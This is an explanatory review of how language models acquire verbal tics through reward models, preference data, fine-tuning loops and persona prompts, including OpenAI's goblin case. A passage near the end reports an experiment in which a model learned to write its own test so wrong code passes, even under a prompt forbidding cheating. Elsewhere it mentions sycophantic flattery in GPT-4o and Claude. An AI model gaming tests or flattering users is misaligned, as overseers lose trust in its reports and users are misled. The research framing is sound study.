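About 100 pairs were enough to make a reward model choose lists 71.5 percent of the time. One busy rater with a fixed preference could supply that many in a few days, and about 20 people produced most of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. But this would happen less easily in practice than in the experiment, where the formatted answer won every added pair, the two answers were otherwise identical, and no other pairs in the data contradicted the pattern. In ordinary data, either luck or a mild preference would produce a far less consistent pattern.

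Policies trained against the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed set. Even the reward model with no added pairs increased the policy's use of formatting, so deleting formatted examples did not remove the preference.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) later extended this from formatting to sentence structure in *Not X, but When*, a study of the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y". They classified a use as unneeded if nothing in the context raised X, or if the answer had already ruled X out. They rewrote answers as "Y, not X", which keeps the content but changes the order. Even where the contrast was unneeded, three reward models preferred the original order in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and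 a fifth preferred the rewritten order.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, as a judge, also preferred answers with an unneeded "not X but Y" contrast to versions that stated only Y. The answers with the contrast scored 0.63 on average, where 0.5 is a tie, and scored almost the same when the contrast was needed. One answer said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not about finally winning but about redemption, although nobody had said it was only about winning. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately.

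### A liking for familiar text

Raters may also prefer whatever wording is most familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to psychological findings that people tend to like and believe text that is easy to process. They write the score that raters' choices imply as

r(y) = u(y) + α × log p0(y) + noise

Here u(y) is how useful the response really is, p0(y) is its probability under a base model, used to measure how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias.

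The estimates of α, the strength of raters' preference for typical text, come from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another's. Part of this preference may not be a bias, since a clear, well-organised answer is both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one that is equally correct.

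If we put this score into the formula for the best policy, the result is

p*(y) = p0(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)/Z

When several answers are equally useful, the factor with u is the same for all of them, so only typicality affects their relative probabilities. For example, a model might tell one of two equally good jokes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the shares become 69 and 31 percent.

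*Verbalized Sampling* fits its α estimate of 0.57 to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula therefore overstates the effect, giving an exponent of 6.7 and a share of 94 percent at β = 0.1. With the same β, the equivalent exponent for a 20-token joke is about 1.29, which raises the 60 percent share only to 63 percent. For a 200-token answer, it is about 1.03. A bias of this size would produce a severe loss of variety only with a smaller β or in combination with other causes.

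Typicality bias can explain why a model asked five times for a coffee joke might tell the one about the coffee that "got mugged" every time. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking models for several answers with a probability for each increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the models could still produce less typical answers.

The theory that raters prefer typical text fits rare words less well. Llama Base hardly ever used "nuanced", so such a preference should have worked against the word. Juzek and Ward's raters tended to prefer words that were unusual for the base model, at least when "nuanced" was absent. Raters could prefer ordinary ideas in formal wording, but then the two preferences would explain different kinds of tics.

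### Habits that start before preference training

Some shared habits don't require raters. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete metaphors after the words "Sure! Happy to help." Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. The metaphors were more varied when the prompt didn't imitate an assistant.

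These models come from three developers and had no preference training, so the shared metaphors must come from the text they learned to predict. That text may include answers from earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

They also tested what fine-tuning adds by training Llama's base model on 950 general examples, 30 metaphors on other topics and one metaphor for each test topic. The added metaphor appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers if it was already the model's most common choice, but in only 1 to 12 percent if it was the sixth most common. A single implausible example, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no effect.

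Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies habits but doesn't introduce them. Their results limit that claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. A phrase that appears in hundreds of example answers could become a new habit in the same way.

Developers often take example answers from other models, which can narrow the range of examples. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of meaning in answers from two versions of OLMo 3. The Think version was trained on the reasoning of two other models, and fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the base model's variety. DPO removed only another 4 percent. For the Instruct version, which was trained on a wider range of sources, fine-tuning removed 38 percent and DPO 23 percent. Instruct started from the fine-tuned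 Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The variety of wording stayed level or rose even as the answers became more alike in meaning, so a narrow range of ideas doesn't necessarily come with stock phrases.

Pretraining text can't explain every difference between assistants. *The Last Fingerprint* reports that Llama models produced no em dashes in its tests, while other developers' models did. It argues that pretraining creates the tendency and later training determines its strength. That later training includes example answers and default instructions as well as raters' judgments.

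### Counting tics at each stage

Open models allow a more direct test, because their developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. Peng and colleagues counted the Mandarin contrast in answers from five families of open models. It was more frequent in the fine-tuned model than in the base model in all five families, and it rose again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version.

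In both of those families' preference data, the contrast was more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, by 14.7 percent for Tülu 3 and 26.5 percent for OLMo 2. If no pair had the contrast in both answers, the answer with it was preferred about 53 percent of the time for Tülu 3 and 56 percent for OLMo 2. The taste explanation predicts a small preference of this kind.

However, these open models did not have much of a tic. Their rates ranged from 0 to 1.41 uses per 10,000 characters, and ten of the twelve versions were below 0.5. The rate was 0.94 in human writing and between 2.4 and 8.7 in five commercial models. The human figure comes from only 38 uses, in answers to different questions. The study shows that the contrast becomes more common during both fine-tuning and DPO, but it does not explain why commercial models use it so much more than the open ones.

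Hamilton and Mimno found a much stronger habit in fiction. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), they had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven common words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories, and "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent. They then searched OLMo 3's training data for the same words. The table gives uses per million words.

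| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Later training fiction | Models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

Imitation alone can't explain these rates, since the words weren't nearly as common in any part of the training data as in the models' stories. The share of training stories with at least one of the eleven words rose from 3.0 percent in the data for fine-tuning to 8.0 percent for DPO and 10.9 percent for reinforcement learning.

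Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, which leaves lighthouse stories as a safe choice. If so, the preference is for harmless stories, and Elias becomes common because he appears in them. But they counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the 8.0 percent rate among preferred stories would not explain why models write about them.

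Preference training can also change choices that hardly appear in the preference data. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that language models name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Across 102 models, the most common recommendation differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of 42 product categories. In three open training pipelines, DPO raised the probability of picking the recommended brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed it little.

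Among 260,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Parikh found only three in which the prompt requested such advice and the preferred answer put the recommended brand first. A chance association with the brand names themselves is therefore an unlikely cause, and the model must have learned a more general preference and applied it to brands. All three pipelines came from the same laboratory and have similar recipes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among pipelines from independent developers would be.

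This taste probably did not come from human raters. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and DPO moved Tülu's choices about 8 points towards the brands that a later version of GPT-4o recommends. For half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers used no judge and took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a much smaller model. Any stylistic habit that Qwen3 32B has and the smaller model lacks therefore appears repeatedly in the preferred answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the DPO stage more as a way to improve reasoning through contrasts between answers than as a way to match people's preferences. In pipelines like these, random error by human raters is not a plausible cause of new tics at the DPO stage, although it may have shaped the models that supplied the answers and judgments.

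### Tests that separate noise from taste

The noise and taste explanations make different predictions about what happens when a developer changes the labels.

| Change | If tics come from luck in the labels | If tics come from shared taste |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed, same labels | Mostly the same tics | Mostly the same tics |
| Fresh pairs and fresh labels | Different tics | The same tics |
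| Many more labels | Weaker tics | Tics of about the same strength |
| New raters, same pairs | Weaker or different tics | The same tics |
| Independent developers | Different tics | The same tics |

Training again with a new seed can't distinguish the two explanations, because every run on the same dataset can learn a chance association in its labels. If tics differ between runs on the same labels, as the outcomes of training on random rewards do, the differences come from chance in the training process. A proper test needs several independent sets of pairs and labels. Peng and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which developers would start from the same fine-tuned model, edit only the preference pairs that contain the contrast, and repeat the training with several seeds.

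The best evidence on whether tics weaken as labels are added is about length and formatting. In the StackExchange experiments described earlier, reward models' excess reliance on both tended to shrink with more data, but the underlying preference for longer answers remained. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that typicality bias would also remain, because a perfectly estimated reward would still include it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a policy trained on 20,000 pairs had about as much formatting bias as one trained on 60,000, but a single reward model had labelled all the pairs, so the result is about additional training, not additional human judgments.

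A developer could run a cheaper version of this test without new labels by splitting a dataset at random, training a reward model on each half, and comparing the bonuses that the two models give to individual words. Bonuses that come from taste would match across the two models, and those that come from luck would be unrelated. If the true preferences for different words varied about as much as the chance errors do, the two sets of bonuses would have a correlation of about 0.5. Splitting the data by rater instead would show which preferences the raters share.

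Relabelling has produced mixed results. Juzek and Ward came close to this test by having new raters judge words that an already trained model overuses, and the raters' preference was barely distinguishable from zero. In the experiment with exaggerated features described earlier, people usually chose answers with lists, as the reward models did, but they disagreed with the models about jargon and vagueness more than half the time. People therefore seem to share a taste for lists but not for jargon.

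Having new people relabel the same pairs would also leave one kind of chance correlation in place, which only new pairs would remove. If "underscore" happened to appear in the more accurate answer in most pairs, careful new raters would choose those answers again, and the labels would still favor the word.

Models from different developers share tics, but that supports the taste explanation only if the developers are independent. Similar pretraining text can produce the same habit without raters, as the base models' metaphors show, and so can training on the same assistant's answers. The models also differ clearly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models favour the name Elara, while others favour Elias. Both names suit the same kind of story, so the models may share a taste in fiction and differ in the name by accident.

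### How taste and luck can combine

Raters' shared taste could determine which kinds of words a model overuses, with chance determining which particular words stand out. Suppose that for each of 50 formal words there are 400 pairs in which only one answer contains the word, and raters tend to prefer that answer by 52.4 to 47.6 percent. This preference adds 0.096 to each word's log-odds, and chance adds or subtracts about 0.1. In a typical sample, about 41 of the words would get a bonus and 9 would get a penalty despite the raters' preference.

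The luckiest word would have log-odds of about 0.32. At β = 0.1, it would become about 25 times as likely, compared with only 2.6 times for a word with no luck either way. Readers would notice the first word and probably miss the second. Someone who then asked new raters about the first word would find only the original slight preference and might wrongly conclude that taste played no part in the tic.

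A model trained on a fresh set of labels would again favour formal words, but a different word would probably stand out. This would fit the decline of "delve" while AI prose stayed formal. To test the combined explanation, researchers would need to count the formal words both individually and as a group. The group's total should be similar from one set of labels to the next, but the ranking of its words by frequency should change.

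## How a tic spreads across contexts and model generations

A tic can outlast the training that produced it and appear in settings where nobody rewarded it. In the best-documented case, which OpenAI described in April 2026, the company found that its models had a habit of mentioning goblins.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and that of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

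Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they clustered among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Choosing it added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the conversation. This one described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as an answer without the setting.

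Some of that gap may come from the prompt, which asks for playful language, and some from the users, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than others do. So OpenAI also looked at training, using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

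OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the score difference. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2 percent is 21, with the creatures ahead in 16. A reward with no preference would put the creatures ahead in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3 percent of the time, and OpenAI singled out this reward because it looked unusual. With hundreds of datasets, chance could not plausibly explain the result. The score difference may have been tiny, since some training methods amplify small differences.

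OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, with invented numbers, the share of answers mentioning a goblin might rise from 1 to 3 percent with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.03 percent without it. Training would produce this pattern if it added about the same amount to the word's log-odds in both settings.

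OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. That is the most likely explanation, but some other part of training could have raised both rates. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI does not report such a run.

### From one model's answers to the next model's examples

Transfer explains how goblins reached ordinary conversations with the same model. To explain how they reached later models, OpenAI describes a loop:

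1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the word more readily.

The loop combines a reward, which multiplies the odds of a word, with fine-tuning on a model's answers, which passes on roughly the rate at which the word already appears in them. Suppose a model would naturally mention goblins in 10 of every million answers, and the reward multiplies this by five each time OpenAI trains a new model. The table shows what would happen over three generations if fine-tuning reproduced the rate in its examples exactly.

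| Training after the first model | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward kept, answers reused | 50 | 250 | 1,250 |
| Reward kept, goblins filtered out of the examples | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reward removed, answers reused | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reward removed, goblins filtered out | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The habit compounds only if both processes continue, but stopping just one leaves it in place. Reuse alone could also strengthen the habit if developers keep the highest-scoring answers and answers that mention goblins score higher, because the chosen examples would then contain more goblins than the model's usual output. Mixing in text from other sources would dilute the habit.

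OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. But the change removed only the prompt that had brought out the habit most strongly. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as other creatures such as raccoons, trolls and ogres. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the reused examples and how much from the reward.

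For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The public learned of it when OpenAI posted the Codex software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction only suppressed the habit, so users who wanted the goblins back could delete it with a command that OpenAI later published.

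### When a habit stays with one persona

A habit learned under one system prompt doesn't always spread to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer thousands of ordinary questions and mention a goblin in each answer. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers, with a single system prompt for each copy, and counted the goblin mentions under other prompts.

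When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit mostly carried over to other prompts. Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5 percent under others. But when the researchers trained a model with the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, and the rate under other prompts was 61.9 percentage points lower. Across four kinds of habit, the habit tended to spread more when the training prompt's effect on the model's internal activity was more like that of having no system prompt.

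This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt affected everything else. Zhao and colleagues ran another experiment that suggests how both could be true. They first trained a model on goblin answers with no system prompt, then on more goblin answers under a distinctive persona. They repeated this with three personas and averaged the results.

| Training | Goblins under the persona | Goblins under other prompts |
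|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Once the habit was part of the model's default behaviour, more training under a persona strengthened it everywhere. OpenAI's models may have been in a similar position, because goblins already appeared in some answers outside the Nerdy setting, and training on reused answers could have added more. This is a guess, since OpenAI has not published the order in which it trained its models on the examples and applied the reward.

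The experiment also differs from OpenAI's training. Every example contained a goblin, and the models were small and learned by imitation, not from a reward. Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning in another experiment, but it tested cheating on programming problems, not word choice. A model trained with an expert-programmer prompt learned to define its own test so that wrong solutions would pass. It cheated on 49.8 percent of problems under that prompt and on 53.6 percent under a prompt that forbade cheating. So a rewarded behaviour can spread well beyond the prompt used in training.

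The researchers also found that they could confine a habit by adding a KL penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt. With this penalty, Llama trained as a "helpful assistant" still mentioned goblins in 64.0 percent of answers under the training prompt, but in only 6.1 percent under other prompts. A developer could use the same method to give one personality a distinctive style without changing the others, and wouldn't need to know in advance which words to watch for.

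### Where the preference for goblins came from

OpenAI's account documents most of the steps in the noise hypothesis. Training rewarded an incidental word, the model used it more, and it entered the next model's training data. But OpenAI does not connect the preference to noisy human labels. It says that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", without describing how it built the reward. The scores could have come from a model trained on human choices, an AI judge with written instructions, or both.

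The reward's consistency doesn't show whether the preference arose by chance or from a systematic bias, because even an accidental bonus is the same every time. If raters compared a few thousand nerdy answers, goblins might have appeared more often in the better ones by luck. A simpler explanation is a systematic bias, in which any judge looking for playful language tends to like creature metaphors. But that doesn't explain the preference for goblins as well, since dragons or robots would have been just as playful. The choice of creature could still be accidental, as could a preference for one formal word among many that raters mildly like.

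The word may also have come from popular culture. OpenAI rejects a broad internet trend as the explanation because it should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, the blogger andreea calls this argument reasonable but insufficient, since internet culture can supply words that a reward then amplifies.

The size of the problem is hard to judge because OpenAI does not give the base rate. A rise of 175 percent could be from 4 goblins to 11 per million answers or per thousand. OpenAI also does not say whether it excluded conversations in which the user mentioned goblins first. These gaps cast little doubt on the habit's existence, since employees and users noticed it independently, but they prevent anyone from comparing the bonus with the increase it caused.

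### From chatbots into human speech

A tic can also reach later models through people. If users pick up a model's favourite words, those words will appear in text that no model wrote, and the people who rate answers may come to prefer them. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that people pick up these words in speech, where nobody can paste in a model's sentence. The 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, which the researchers screened to leave out scripted episodes.

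They identified ChatGPT's favourite words by having OpenAI's models edit human texts and seeing which words became more common. They then estimated how often people would have said each one without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of words that the models neither favoured nor avoided. They chose the weights so that the mix's frequency over time matched that of the favourite word before ChatGPT's release.

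In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes with "delve" was about 44 percent above the estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 percent confidence interval, 22 to 63 percent). The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts and 9 percent in a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and 8 became less common, 2 of them clearly. The researchers found no comparable change when they repeated the analysis with dates before ChatGPT, so an older trend is an unlikely explanation.

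Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and by early 2026 it was 35 percent below the estimate in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as an AI word. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their estimates.

An experiment with 496 participants tested whether talking to a chatbot can change a person's vocabulary. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one synonym over another for several things, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When later asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about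 its vocabulary.

Because the synonyms were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the chatbot caused the change, at least for a few minutes. It can't show how long the change lasts. Everyone also already uses the word "mug", so taking it up is much easier than starting to say "delve".

### Could borrowed words return to training?

Yakura and colleagues argue that models have already influenced human language, so it can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training data. For single words, this effect looks small so far. If all of a base model's training text used "delve" 44 percent more often, the model would start with about 1.44 times the odds of using it, and under the formula for the best policy, the finished assistant's odds would rise by the same factor. By comparison, "underscore" was 29 times as common in Llama's instruction-trained version as in its base version.

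Text that models wrote or edited is probably a much larger source. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in the biomedical abstracts of 2024, and a developer who trains on those abstracts adds that overuse to the training data, whether or not any scientist has started saying the word. Fine-tuning data can have an even stronger effect, because there is far less of it and the model learns to imitate it closely.

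Ratings are a more worrying route because training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. The 63 percent preference for the chatbot's synonym is well above the 52.4 percent preference that Juzek and Ward found for abstracts with more of Llama's words. However, it was measured minutes after the game and concerned names for things, not prose style. Yakura and colleagues did not ask participants to rate answers, so it is still unclear whether regular chatbot users favour a model's style when they label preferences.

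If raters come to prefer words they read often, an accident in the labels could become a shared taste. Suppose a word is first rewarded by chance in one company's labels, and millions of people then read it every day until it seems natural. New raters would prefer the word, and researchers who tested fresh labels could wrongly conclude that taste had caused the tic from the start. To avoid this mistake, they would need labels from before the word became popular. Familiarity can also make people avoid a word, as the decline of "delve" in speech suggests. Juzek and Ward's raters tended to reject abstracts with "nuanced", so raters' reactions to familiar words could remove a tic as well as reinforce it.

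### How developers remove tics

Few developers have traced a tic as far as OpenAI traced the goblins. More often, they publish an instruction against a tic or announce an improvement without identifying the cause. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which it says come across as disingenuous. It does not say why Claude overused them or how much the instruction helps.

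In Boggia's tests, a one-line instruction cut the Italian "not X but Y" contrast by about 70 percent. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, have had less success using instructions to suppress "load-bearing", a builder's term that Claude applies to functions and paragraphs. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, cites one user's count of 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7. The count may be imprecise, but many users complained of the same change. They added rules against the word to Claude Code's file of standing instructions, and still reported it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

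Jadhav argues that only a new model can really remove such a habit, and gives the phrase "You're absolutely right!" as an earlier example. In July 2025, a user answered "Yes please" to a Claude Code prompt about whether to delete some code, and Claude Code responded with that phrase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September and said it had trained the model to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily. By the new year, complaints were about other words, though Jadhav acknowledges that this doesn't prove the release was responsible.

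These two tics may have different origins. Jadhav connects the agreeable opening to 2023 research from Anthropic, in which human raters shared a tendency to prefer answers that agreed with them. Raters have no such obvious reason to like "load-bearing". Its sudden rise between two versions from one company would fit an accident of training, though a change in the example answers could also have caused it.

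Preference data can also fail to reveal a problem. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to validate users. According to Wu and colleagues, the company's standard evaluations and preference signals had not detected the change. If users or raters like each flattering answer when they see it, collecting more ratings of the same kind will not reveal the habit.

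Xiaomi published a more technical diagnosis in September 2026, two days after it replaced the model behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The model sometimes issued the same command to an outside program more than once in a single response, which is not a verbal tic. Wu and colleagues also describe announcements in which OpenAI and Anthropic promise less stock terminology and jargon. OpenAI illustrated its improvements with selected examples, not with rates across ordinary tasks. Anthropic's claim for Claude Opus 5.5 has some outside support, because Clark and colleagues found fewer hard-to-read constructions in it than in Opus 5.

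Developers seem to have thoroughly suppressed the best-known tics. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88 percent less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing in general 29 percent less often than human writers. But its rate of describing what things are not is 12 times the human rate. According to Yakura and colleagues, later GPT models also removed "delve" from texts they edited, leaving the word rarer than in the human originals.

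If training had only stopped rewarding these habits by accident, we would expect their frequency to settle near the human rate. It fell well below that rate, which suggests that developers targeted the habits or that new training penalised them for some other reason. At least some of the turnover in models' favourite words is therefore probably not due to chance.
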